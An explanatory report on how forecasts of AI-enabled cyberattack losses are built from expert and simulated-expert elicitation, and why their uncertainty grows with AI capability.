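# Why AI risk forecasts become less certain as capability rises, and how to state that uncertainty

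## What is a risk forecast at a given level of AI capability?

An AI risk forecast is a numerical estimate of the harm that AI systems will cause, or help people cause, over a given period. The practice is new, and most leading AI developers instead manage risk through capability thresholds. They test a model for a dangerous skill and add safeguards once it passes a set level. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that this procedure measures the skill but not the harm, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce the harm.

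A study that the organisation SaferAI published in December 2025 models the yearly damage, in dollars, from nine kinds of cyberattack. It gives three estimates for each kind: for attackers without useful AI, with the best AI of the day, and with an AI more capable than any that then existed. Records of past attacks support the estimate without AI, while the estimate for the most capable AI is based on what people expect an unbuilt system to do.

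### Risk and expected loss

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives a definition of risk that engineers still teach. A risk analysis lists what can go wrong, how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do, and the risk is the whole list. A hazard is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in a liner. Similarly, an AI that can write working malware is a hazard, and the risk depends on who gets hold of it, what they attempt and how well their targets defend themselves.

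Analysts often reduce the list to one number by multiplying likelihood by damage. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, an engineering textbook page, calls the result an expected value and measures it in euros per year. For cyberattacks Murray and colleagues multiply four quantities, which they call risk factors:

**expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success**

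In an invented example, 200 attackers without AI each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The result is 2,000 attempts, 40 successes and an expected loss of $2 million a year. If AI draws in 50 more attackers, raises attempts to 16 each and lifts the success rate to 5%, with the same damage per success, there are 4,000 attempts, 200 successes and an expected loss of $10 million a year. The uplift, meaning the change due to AI, is a factor of five (1.25 × 1.6 × 2.5).

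An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so Murray and colleagues estimate its probability of success by estimating the chance of each step, assuming the previous step succeeded, and multiplying these chances. Three steps with chances of 50%, 40% and 10% give the 2% in the example. If AI helps only with the hardest step, raising its chance from 10% to 25%, the attack's chance of success rises from 2% to 5%. Much of an estimated uplift can therefore come from a single bottleneck, or from a mistaken guess about one.

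Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as "probability times consequence". A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2 billion has the same expected value as a certain loss of $2 million, but few people would treat the two alike. They wanted risk expressed as a curve that gives the probability of exceeding each amount of damage, and then as a family of such curves, because the analyst is also unsure which curve is right. Expected loss is still useful for comparing one level of AI capability with another, if it is reported with a range.

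Multiplying averages is exact only if the factors vary independently. The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that it does not measure how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, although an easier attack would plausibly attract more people.

### Stating a level of capability

A forecast for a given level of capability has to specify that level, usually with a benchmark, which is a standardised set of tasks on which testers can score many AI systems. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" tasks, which are security puzzles like those in hacking competitions. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws.

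It isn't obvious what a score of 55% means for a criminal's chances of success, so the researchers use specific tasks to interpret it. They rank the tasks by difficulty (for Cybench, by how long the fastest human team took) and pick five that range from easy to hard. For each one, they ask experts to imagine an AI that solves that task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten, but mostly fails at anything harder. The experts then estimate how well attackers with full access to that AI would do in the real world.

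The forecast depends heavily on that last inference. Solving puzzles is some evidence of skill at breaking into a company's server, but much weaker evidence of skill at deceiving its staff. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for deception and used the two they had. In an online discussion of SaferAI's post about the project, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the team called the reliance on just two benchmarks "probably the main limitation of the current approach".

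The three estimates for each kind of attack correspond to three levels:

- **Baseline:** attackers get no meaningful help from AI. In practice this means an AI that could not solve even the easiest of the chosen tasks. The figures come from incident data and case studies, largely from before criminals used AI widely. They are still uncertain, since attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet.
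- **State-of-the-art (SOTA) level:** attackers have the best AI available when the study was made, here October 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had then solved 55% of the Cybench tasks, and an OpenAI coding agent 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The label keeps its date when better systems appear.
- **Saturated level:** attackers have an AI that solves every task in both benchmarks. Benchmark saturation is the point at which scores are so near the maximum that a test no longer separates stronger from weaker systems.

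When the experts made their estimates, no AI was close to the saturated level. The best BountyBench score was 12.5%, so the experts had to consider a hypothetical system that nobody had seen criminals use. Estimates at this level are also inherently vague, because a perfect score sets a minimum for what the AI can do but no maximum.

### When a capability arrives, and what follows if it does

The saturated estimate describes what attackers would do with such an AI, but not when the AI will exist. An estimate of harm that assumes a stated capability exists is a conditional forecast. An unconditional forecast is an estimate of how much harm to expect in a particular year, all things considered, without assuming that the capability exists.

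A recent example of a conditional forecast is *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which John Halstead and Luca Righetti wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in July 2026. A worm is malicious software that spreads itself from machine to machine. Halstead and Righetti surveyed a small group of security experts and skilled forecasters about a world in which AI has made the hardest part of building a destructive worm widely available. Under that condition, the respondents' median estimate of the chance that some worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was about three times as high as without it. Their median estimate of total expected damage per year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Someone who thinks the capability is years away can still accept both figures, because they are conditional on the capability being available.

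To get from conditional to unconditional, a forecaster weights each outcome by its probability:

**expected loss = P(capability arrives) × loss if it does + P(it does not) × loss if it does not**

The invented attack causes a loss of $2 million a year without the capability and $10 million with it. If the capability has a 30% chance of being available next year, the unconditional expected loss is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2, or $4.4 million. This figure changes with uncertainty about both timing and harm. A 10% chance of arrival gives $2.8 million, and a 60% chance gives $6.8 million. If the chance stays at 30%, a conditional loss of $3 million gives $2.3 million, and one of $100 million gives $31.4 million.

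The merged number can also hide a disagreement. A second forecaster who puts the chance of arrival at 60% and the conditional loss at only $6 million also gets $4.4 million, despite disagreeing with the first on both parts. Resolving the two disagreements would take different evidence, because progress in AI bears on the chance of arrival, while what attackers do with the tools they have bears on the loss. Once the capability exists, its timing is no longer uncertain, but the harm may be as uncertain as before.

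Conditional forecasts usually depend on other assumptions that are easy to forget. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, either by getting round its safeguards or by running a modified copy of a freely downloadable model. Their warning about more successful attacks also assumes that defences do not improve. They call their results illustrative and tell readers not to take them as predictions of real losses in the coming years.

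### Reading a range

A forecast's range can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose each attempt is known to have a 2% chance of success. Then 2,000 attempts a year would produce 40 successes on average, but in most years the count would fall between about 28 and 52 by chance. This chance variation is called aleatory uncertainty, and research cannot remove it. Now suppose nobody knows the success rate, and anything from 0.5% to 8% seems possible. The expected number of successes could then be anywhere from 10 to 160. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced by better evidence.

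Kaplan and Garrick make a related distinction between frequency, a measurable result of repeated trials, and probability, a numerical measure of someone's state of knowledge. An attack's success rate is a frequency, and an expert uses probability to describe their uncertainty about that rate. The ranges in the SaferAI study express only the experts' uncertainty about average values. Murray and colleagues point out in the methodology paper that this probably understates total risk where rare, enormous losses dominate.

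When estimates are lopsided, the choice of average matters. Suppose five experts estimate an annual loss at $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $10 million and $184 million. The median, or middle value, is $3 million, and it would stay the same however high the top estimate was. The mean, the sum divided by five, is $40 million, which is higher than four of the five estimates. Expected loss is by definition a mean, so one expert's extreme estimate can largely determine it.

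Forecasters also report ranges of different widths. A 90% interval is one the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The interquartile range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so the forecaster thinks it has only a 50% chance of containing the true value. Murray and colleagues draw interquartile ranges on their main charts, and a reader who mistakes them for 90% intervals will think the estimates are much more certain than they are. If the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve and the top of the interquartile range is ten times its bottom, the top of the 90% interval is about 275 times its bottom.

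Those widths are ratios because the loss formula multiplies four risk factors, so errors in the factors multiply too. An expert whose estimate of each factor is twice the true value overstates the loss sixteenfold. Dollar differences represent such errors poorly. A range from $1 million to $10 million is narrower in dollars than one from $100 million to $200 million, but it reflects much greater uncertainty because its ends differ by a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude, rather than a factor of two.

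Evidence that forecasts become less certain as capability rises must show that the ratio between high and low estimates grows, not just the gap in dollars. If AI made every expert multiply their estimate by five, the dollar gap between them would also grow fivefold, but they would disagree exactly as much as before because the ratio would stay the same.

### How experts supply the numbers

No dataset records what attackers do with an AI that does not exist, so the inputs come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements and ranges from specialists. The SaferAI study follows the IDEA protocol, one of five commonly used methods that ISPOR's *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* describe for healthcare decisions. The name stands for its four steps:

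1. **Investigate:** each expert studies the question alone and gives a private estimate.
2. **Discuss:** the experts see one another's answers and compare reasons, with a facilitator.
3. **Estimate:** each expert privately gives a second and final estimate. Nobody has to agree with the group.
4. **Aggregate:** the organisers combine the final estimates mathematically.

For each quantity, the experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and their best guess, and then state how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, chose this format because earlier research had shown that it reduces overconfidence. The stated confidence is essential because the same range is a much stronger claim at 95% than at 60%.

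Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. In each round, each person had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten risk factors at each of five levels of AI capability. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from a language model prompted to play five different experts.

To combine the answers, the researchers fit a probability curve to each one. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for each risk factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The spread of the results reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

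How much to trust such ranges depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the ranges contain the truth. An expert who gives 80% intervals is well calibrated if about eight in ten of them include the right answer. Hemming and colleagues tested this with 76 participants, who estimated 14 quantities to be measured on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and turtle strandings. Pooled group estimates almost always outperformed individual ones, and discussion followed by a second round improved both. The researchers could score the estimates because monitoring programmes soon supplied the true values. The saturated level in the SaferAI study had no true value to collect when the experts answered.

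## What did studies find when experts moved from current to future systems?

SaferAI has twice asked cybersecurity specialists to judge the same attack at several levels of AI capability, in a small pilot published in March 2025 and in the larger study of December 2025. Both times, the experts gave higher estimates and disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. A GovAI survey about computer worms found a similar rise in estimates. The evidence that uncertainty grows is weaker than the evidence that estimates rise. It comes mainly from two panels of fewer than ten people each, and some published measures of spread would have increased even if the experts had agreed as closely as before.

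### The pilot

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked about one step of one attack, in which a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large American company must develop and deploy malware there. Professional forecasters on a separate project had put the group's chance of success at this step at 25% without AI. Experts in the pilot study estimated how much that chance would rise if the group could use an AI that solved a given Cybench task but nothing harder.

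The researchers chose five tasks. The fastest human team took seven minutes on the easiest and five and a half hours on the hardest. Of 20 specialists invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop. The researchers removed responses from two people who had misread the question, and the published answers cover seven people on the two easiest tasks and five on the other three.

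The experts worked in two groups, which saw the same material but held separate discussions. For each task, everyone wrote down a probability, read their group's answers, discussed them for five minutes and gave a final figure. Nobody gave a range, so the pilot measures how much the experts disagreed, but not how unsure each of them was.

These are the results, worked out from the individual final answers in the paper's appendix:

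| Fastest human time on the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A average | Group B average | Lowest and highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 25.5% to 30% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 27% to 45% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 30% to 45% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 33% to 60% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 38% to 75% |

The gap between the groups' highest and lowest answers grew from about one percentage point for the easiest task to 34 for the hardest, and the ratio between them rose from 1.2 to 2. Both the gap and the ratio fell at the third task, which some experts thought was less useful to an attacker, or less difficult, than its solving time suggested.

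Almost all the disagreement about the hardest task was between the two groups. Group A's three members answered 70%, 70% and 75%, while both members of Group B answered 38%. Group A thought that an AI able to solve such puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while Group B thought that isolated puzzles had little bearing on the messier work of a real attack. With only five people, the split may reflect two schools of thought among specialists, or it may have arisen because members of each group influenced one another in discussion.

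Whether relative disagreement grew also depends on whether the 25% baseline is subtracted first. With it subtracted, the implied uplift ranges from 0.5 to 5 percentage points for the easiest task, a tenfold range, and from 13 to 50 points for the hardest, only about a fourfold range. The tenfold range means little, however, because everyone agreed that the weakest AI would add almost nothing.

Murray and colleagues summarise the pilot with three estimates of the chance of success: 25% without AI, 30–35% with the models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that saturates Cybench. They do not define the two ranges. The first looks like an interpolation between the experts' average answers for the pilot's first two tasks, 28% and 36%. The models Murray and colleagues had in mind, such as OpenAI's o1, could reliably solve most tasks that took humans up to about half an hour, which falls between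 the times for those two tasks.

The range of 40–65% is harder to interpret. The experts' final answers on the hardest task ran from 38% to 75%, with an overall average of 58%, so the published range is narrower than the span of their views. An AI that could solve this task but nothing harder also would not have saturated the benchmark, because Cybench has four tasks that took humans longer, including one that took about 24 hours.

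### How the nine models turn answers into a distribution

The December study covers nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs. They also include data theft, ransomware and sabotage of electricity networks. The nine human experts considered only ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms.

Murray and colleagues represent each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which every quantity has a probability distribution and arrows show which quantities depend on which others. At the top is the benchmark result, expressed as the hardest task the AI can solve. Arrows lead from it to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success at each step. The chance of success is still the product of the chances of the steps, but each of them now also depends on the benchmark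 result, *B*:

**P(success) = P(step 1 | B) × P(step 2 | step 1, B) × … × P(step n | step n−1, B)**

The vertical bar means "given". Each step depends only on the one before it, because an attack that fails at any step fails as a whole. Changing the level of *B* changes all the distributions that depend on it, so the same network can produce the Baseline, SOTA and saturated estimates. To save the experts' time, the researchers did not ask about any factor whose probability was at least 85% without AI. AI could have multiplied such a probability by at most 1.18.

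To represent an expert's answers about probabilities, the researchers use a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean in either direction. For quantities they use a PERT distribution, which has a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*. Its mean is:

**mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6**

They treat the expert's best guess as *m* and adjust *a* and *b* until the curve matches the expert's stated range and confidence.

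With this formula, an expert's uncertainty affects the mean estimate. Suppose an expert's best guess is 500 attackers, and the fitted minimum and maximum are 300 and 2,000. The mean is 717. If the expert becomes less sure how high the number might go, and the maximum rises to 5,000, the mean rises to 1,217 even though the best guess is still 500. An expert can therefore appear to expect more harm from a future system when they are only less certain about it, if their doubt is mostly on the high side.

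The result of a simulation depends on whether each run takes all its risk factors from the same expert. Suppose one expert thinks AI will triple both the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and another thinks it will change neither. Drawing one expert at a time gives a ninefold increase in half the runs and no increase in the other half, with a mean of five. Drawing each factor from a randomly chosen expert would give a threefold increase, which neither expert believes, in half the runs, and the mean would be four. Murray and colleagues drew one expert at a time to preserve the links between each person's answers, since an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may well be pessimistic about others.

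### Human estimates of ransomware risk

The human panel estimated large increases in total risk at both the SOTA level of October 2025 and the saturated level. A minority of very high simulated values pulled the mean of the resulting distribution above its interquartile range, so more than three-quarters of the values were below average. If the logarithm of the loss followed a bell curve, this would happen only when the top of the interquartile range was more than six times the bottom.

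The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. As the benchmark tasks became harder, disagreement about quantities grew, while disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly the same. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be simply because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, while quantities have no such limit.

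The stable probabilities conflict with the pilot, where experts' probability estimates moved far apart. This may be because the pilot's two groups never compared answers, whereas the later study brought its experts together in one workshop between rounds. The difference may also reflect the pilot's small size, since two or three different participants could have changed its result. The two studies are not fully independent, because Omer Nevo and Adam Swanda took part in the pilot and co-authored the December report.

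Murray and colleagues describe the growing disagreement about quantities as an increase in variance, but variance grows when the estimates rise, even if the ratios between them stay the same.

The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group average, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement as a reason for doubt. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and that distance. A value of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always widened with distance, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The correlations were between 0.08 and 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts became less confident when they disagreed with the group, and others hardly did. The correlations don't measure calibration, because the whole group could be wrong.

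The simulation gives all nine experts equal weight, so each supplies about a ninth of the runs and individual mistakes matter. One expert estimated one risk factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of capability.

The estimates also rose faster for factors linked to BountyBench than for those linked to Cybench. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether this was because BountyBench is more relevant to real attacks or because the five tasks chosen from it cover a wider range of difficulty.

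### Flatter curves and heavier tails

Two charts in the December report seem at first to conflict on whether uncertainty grows with capability. The first shows probability curves for the average annual loss in all nine scenarios. The curves almost always become wider and flatter from Baseline to SOTA to saturated. Simulated experts supplied the AI estimates for eight of the nine scenarios. The second chart compares the human and simulated panels on the ransomware scenario only. The human curves grow heavier tails as capability rises, meaning that extreme values lie further out relative to the middle of the distribution. The simulated experts' curves show no clear pattern, and their spread is smallest at SOTA.

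The explanation is that the first chart shows spread in dollars, while the second removes differences of scale. To do this, Murray and colleagues subtract the median from every value and divide the result by the width of the interquartile range. An invented example, in millions of dollars, shows the effect:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | 95th percentile | 95th percentile after rescaling |
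|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting distribution | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Everything ten times larger | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Ten times larger, with a heavier tail | 10 | 20 | 40 | 200 | 6.0 |

The second distribution is ten times as wide in dollars as the first, and its curve is flatter because the area under a probability curve is always one. But after rescaling, the two are identical. The simulated experts' estimates are more like the second row, and the human experts' estimates are more like the third.

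Flattening alone is therefore weak evidence that forecasts become less certain. The heavier tails in the human estimates are better evidence, because a change of scale can't produce them. We would also expect them if the ratio between high and low estimates had grown. But the result comes from nine people and one scenario, and it depends partly on the shape of the curves the researchers fitted to the answers.

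Murray and colleagues looked for the source of the uncertainty by measuring how much the distribution of total loss changes when one risk factor is fixed. Across the nine scenarios, the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to a similar degree, so better data on any one of them would still leave much of the spread in total loss.

### Simulated experts compared with human ones

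The December study used Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose Cybench score helped define the SOTA level, to simulate its five experts, or personas. The researchers ran only one round because a second had not noticeably improved the answers in early trials. A human cybersecurity expert then reviewed all the simulated estimates of uplift for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but the simulated quantities were as much as 70% lower. If two quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 9% of the correct value. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one, and the gap widened as the tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues conclude that the simulated results may be systematically too low, which would affect the other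 eight scenarios.

The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the human experts did. They sometimes gave a lower uplift for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt specified that this AI could solve all the easier tasks too. The total risk based on the human panel's answers rose steadily with task difficulty, perhaps partly because the experts saw all the task descriptions together and felt they ought to keep raising their estimates.

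These weaknesses help to explain an odd result. Estimated risk was higher at the SOTA level than at Baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. It was lower in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. In their written reasons, the simulated experts claimed that the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, though they thought the most capable attackers could limit the problem.

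The lower risk in these two scenarios also has a statistical explanation. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline estimates, which lowers the mean. In the earlier example, a best guess of 500 attackers with limits of 300 and 2,000 gave a mean of 717. With the same best guess and limits of 300 and 700, the mean falls to 500, a drop of 30%. The lower risk is therefore poor evidence that AI was making attackers less effective in October 2025.

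Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels more systematically in *Scalable Delphi*. Fritz also co-authored the December report (Barrett et al.). Lorenz and Fritz gave five personas the questions from both SaferAI studies, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for one panel and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 for another. They ran two rounds, unlike the December study. Another AI, acting as mediator, summarised the first-round answers anonymously for the panel.

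On the pilot's five questions, GPT-5.1's mean answers differed from Group A's by an average of 5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.1's differed by 12.8. The two human groups differed by 16.6. A simulated panel could therefore match one group closely and be far from the other, which makes agreement with "the experts" a loose standard here.

On the ransomware questions, both simulated panels again came close to the human medians for probabilities but not for the number of attackers or attempts. This time the errors went in different directions, with Claude Opus 4.1 giving larger increases than the humans at high capability and GPT-5.1 staying closer to the starting values. The low estimates in the December study may therefore be specific to the model it used.

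One large discrepancy came from an ambiguous question. According to the briefing for the ransom estimate, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by victims who pay, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median at every level of capability. Claude Opus 4.1's answers started close to the human figures but rose to 1.7 times them at the highest level.

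In a simulated panel, five personas played by one model are a poor substitute for five people, and their close agreement is no sign that the answer is well known. In the first round on the ransomware questions, different personas using the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using first-round spread and differences between models as signals of uncertainty, in preference to the final spread within one panel.

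They also tested simulated experts on questions with known answers, by withholding one AI system's benchmark score and asking the panel to predict it from other systems' scores. The two leading models' predictions were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true score 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On CyberGym, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce software vulnerabilities, the largest error came when the withheld system had outperformed every system the panel was shown. The panel faced a larger version of this problem in the December study, where it had to judge an AI better than any yet observed.

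In the third human study that Lorenz and Fritz reproduced, published in 2019 by Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The ranges from the human panel and both simulated panels widened with later dates and greater warming, mostly on the high side. The panels' central estimates also diverged, and for 2300 with high warming, the medians from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 differed by a factor of 2.6. Both models may have been trained on the original study, so their agreement with it is weak evidence of skill. But the human answers show that even in a field with much better physical measurements than cybercrime, estimates spread out as they move further from the data.

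In all three reproductions, simulated panels' estimates were closest to human medians near known starting points. In longer extrapolations, the estimates moved away from those medians and panel members disagreed more with each other. In the December study, by contrast, the simulated experts' uncertainty had no clear relation to capability. Whether simulated panels show the pattern therefore seems to depend on the model, the questions and the procedure.

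### The worm survey

In the GovAI survey, John Halstead and Luca Righetti specified what criminals could do with an AI, which SaferAI's experts had to infer from a solved puzzle. They asked respondents to suppose that a study had found frontier AI enabling a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone and full-time for three months, to write an "elite exploit". This is code that can take control of widely used software without any action by the user, and the researchers consider it the hardest part of a destructive worm to make.

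The survey's point of comparison was a world where AI stopped improving. This is not a Baseline in SaferAI's sense, because attackers would still have the AI of 2025. Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute between July 2025 and January 2026. In each wave, 17 to 21 security experts and forecasters with strong records took part. By default, respondents were to assume that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards.

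The researchers estimated the risk in two ways. They asked for the overall probability and damage directly, and they also built a model with five classes of attacker. For each class, the chance of an attack in a given year, *p*, is the probability that the class is capable of one multiplied by the probability that at least one member is willing. The chance of at least one major attack is then:

**P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₅)**

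The expected loss is the chance of at least one attack multiplied by the damage from an attack. As an invented example, if each class has a 2% chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack is 9.6%. With damage of $10 billion, the expected loss is $0.96 billion a year. If AI raises one class's chance to 20%, the overall chance rises to 26% and the expected loss to $2.6 billion a year.

The damage from an attack is the same in both calculations, so uncertainty about it affects both results in the same proportion and can't make the second less certain than the first. The second calculation can add uncertainty about capability, and about how willing people who previously had no means to launch a worm would be to do so. But the condition fixes what a quarter of one class can do, which removes some of the uncertainty about capability. The range therefore need not widen in this design when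 the AI is more capable.

In the model, the condition raises the expected damage from the first major attack by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with wide confidence intervals. The respondents' direct estimates of the risk also rose severalfold. Halstead and Righetti report that their own estimates, the median expert's and the median forecaster's were broadly of the same order of magnitude. Respondents disagreed strongly about particular inputs, above all how willing states are to release such worms and how capable mid-level attackers are.

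Those headline figures are medians. A median can triple while the range around it widens, narrows or keeps the same proportions, so the figures support the claim that estimates rise with capability but not that they spread out. The agreement on magnitude does suggest that experts may agree more closely when a question states what attackers can do than when they have to infer it from a benchmark. The survey cannot confirm this, because the same people did not answer both kinds of question.

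The median expert estimated that the condition would be met in 2031, and the median forecaster estimated 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model far better at writing exploits than its predecessors, and Halstead and Righetti now think the dates look too late.

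## Why do the estimates spread as capability rises?

Forecasters have less evidence about more capable AI, and their uncertainty about each risk factor compounds because the loss formula multiplies the factors together. Some sources of uncertainty widen the ranges that experts give, but others, such as how defenders react, are mostly outside SaferAI's calculation, so its published ranges don't include them. The choice of statistic and the shape of the fitted curves also affect the measured spread, and can make disagreement look larger or smaller than it is.

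### Where the incident data stop

Murray and colleagues could check their Baseline for ransomware against real-world data. They assume ten criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year. About 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs a small firm about $0.8 million, for a total of about $102 million a year. The inputs are rough. Industry reports put the average ransom payment in 2024 and early 2025, for companies of all sizes, between $550,000 and $3.9 million. But if every ransomware criminal earned as much as those in the risk model, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis reported an actual total of $813 million for 2024.

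When the total is known, forecasters can check their estimates of the factors against it. If there are twice as many groups as assumed, they must be making fewer attempts, succeeding less often or collecting smaller ransoms than assumed, or total payments would be higher than they are. Errors in the factors therefore tend to offset one another, so the total is less uncertain than it would be if the errors were independent. At the saturated level, forecasters lose this check as well as the direct records, because nobody knows the total damage from an AI that does not exist.

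Even the Baseline goes out of date. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold over one year and fell 50% over another. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also expect attacks made without AI to become harder to observe, as criminals use AI in less obvious ways. Their paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts and shares several authors with the SaferAI study. They add that the usual trackers of software vulnerabilities don't record whether AI played a part, and that experts struggle to make informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on.

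### From a benchmark task to a step in an attack

Without records, experts have to infer an attacker's success from the tasks an AI can solve. Murray and colleagues matched each risk factor to one of their two benchmarks, but for several factors neither was a good match. They used Cybench for ransom negotiations, reasoning that its cryptography tasks partly indicate how well an AI could encrypt a victim's files. They acknowledge that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

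The chance that a victim pays was one of the probabilities the human experts disagreed about most. Many found it hard to infer this chance from an AI's performance on a coding or security puzzle. One argument was that an AI's skills used to improve together, so a good coder was usually a good negotiator too, but newer training methods can produce an AI that is much better at technical work without being much better at writing.

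Experts' estimates can spread as AI becomes more capable, even if no expert becomes less sure, because a fixed disagreement about how well skills transfer has larger effects when the AI is stronger. Suppose one expert thinks 10% of an AI's benchmark ability carries over to real attacks and another thinks 90% does. If a weaker AI would double attackers' success rate with full transfer, the two experts expect it to multiply the rate by 1.1 and 1.9, so their estimates differ by a factor of 1.7. If a stronger AI would multiply the rate by 10 with full transfer, they expect it to multiply the rate by 1.9 and 9.1, so their estimates differ by a factor of 4.8.

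The stated level of capability is also an approximation. The OpenAI coding agent that set the SOTA level on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in SaferAI's ordering of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. To convert this result into a single level, Murray and colleagues added the five ranks, which gave 113. They then added up the ranks from the easiest task onward and stopped at task 14, where the total was 105, because including task 15 would have taken it past 113. They therefore treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The real agent had solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder tasks. This doubt disappears at the saturated level, where the AI solves every task and their ranking no longer matters.

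### One bottleneck after another

A weak AI changes only a few steps of an attack, and the rest keep their Baseline values. With a strong AI, forecasters have to re-estimate almost every step. The ransomware Baseline has nine technical steps that can fail. Their most likely chances of success are 60%, 50%, 70%, 85%, 65%, 90%, 90%, 85% and 80%, which multiply to the 6.4% above. If AI made the 50% step certain, the overall chance would double to 12.8%, and the 60% step would become the weakest. Making that step certain too would raise the overall chance to 21% and leave the 65% step as the weakest.

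As technical obstacles fall, the forecast depends more on obstacles that no benchmark measures. Some experts on the human panel argued that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. LockBit, one of the best-known operations, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could manage alone with old, freely available code, and the reply was that victims take threats seriously only from a group with a reputation. The experts also discussed how often gangs would attack. AI could save gangs a great deal of technical work, but they might not attack much more often if each attempt increased the risk of attracting attention.

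Bottlenecks can also make estimates jump. For the first step, breaking into the victim's network, the experts' estimates hardly rose for the easier tasks, then rose sharply and levelled off again. Two experts may agree on the size of such a jump but expect it at different levels of capability. They will then disagree widely about the levels between those two points, but hardly at all about higher levels.

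### Reactions and new kinds of attack

Incident data reflect how defenders and criminals reacted to past attacks, but forecasters considering a much stronger AI have to predict reactions that haven't happened. Murray and colleagues hold defences constant, partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

Suppose AI would raise yearly losses from criminal attacks fivefold if nobody reacted. If companies respond with defences that halve the attackers' success rate, losses rise only 2.5-fold. If the higher profits instead attract twice as many criminals, losses rise tenfold. The two outcomes differ by a factor of four, even though the starting assumptions are the same. A 10% rise in losses would probably not provoke either reaction, so this uncertainty grows with the size of the change.

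Adding reactions to SaferAI's calculation would be difficult because the arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop. Jackson and colleagues point out that such a network needs extensions before it can represent feedback. For example, profits attract attackers, their attacks prompt better defences, and those defences reduce profits.

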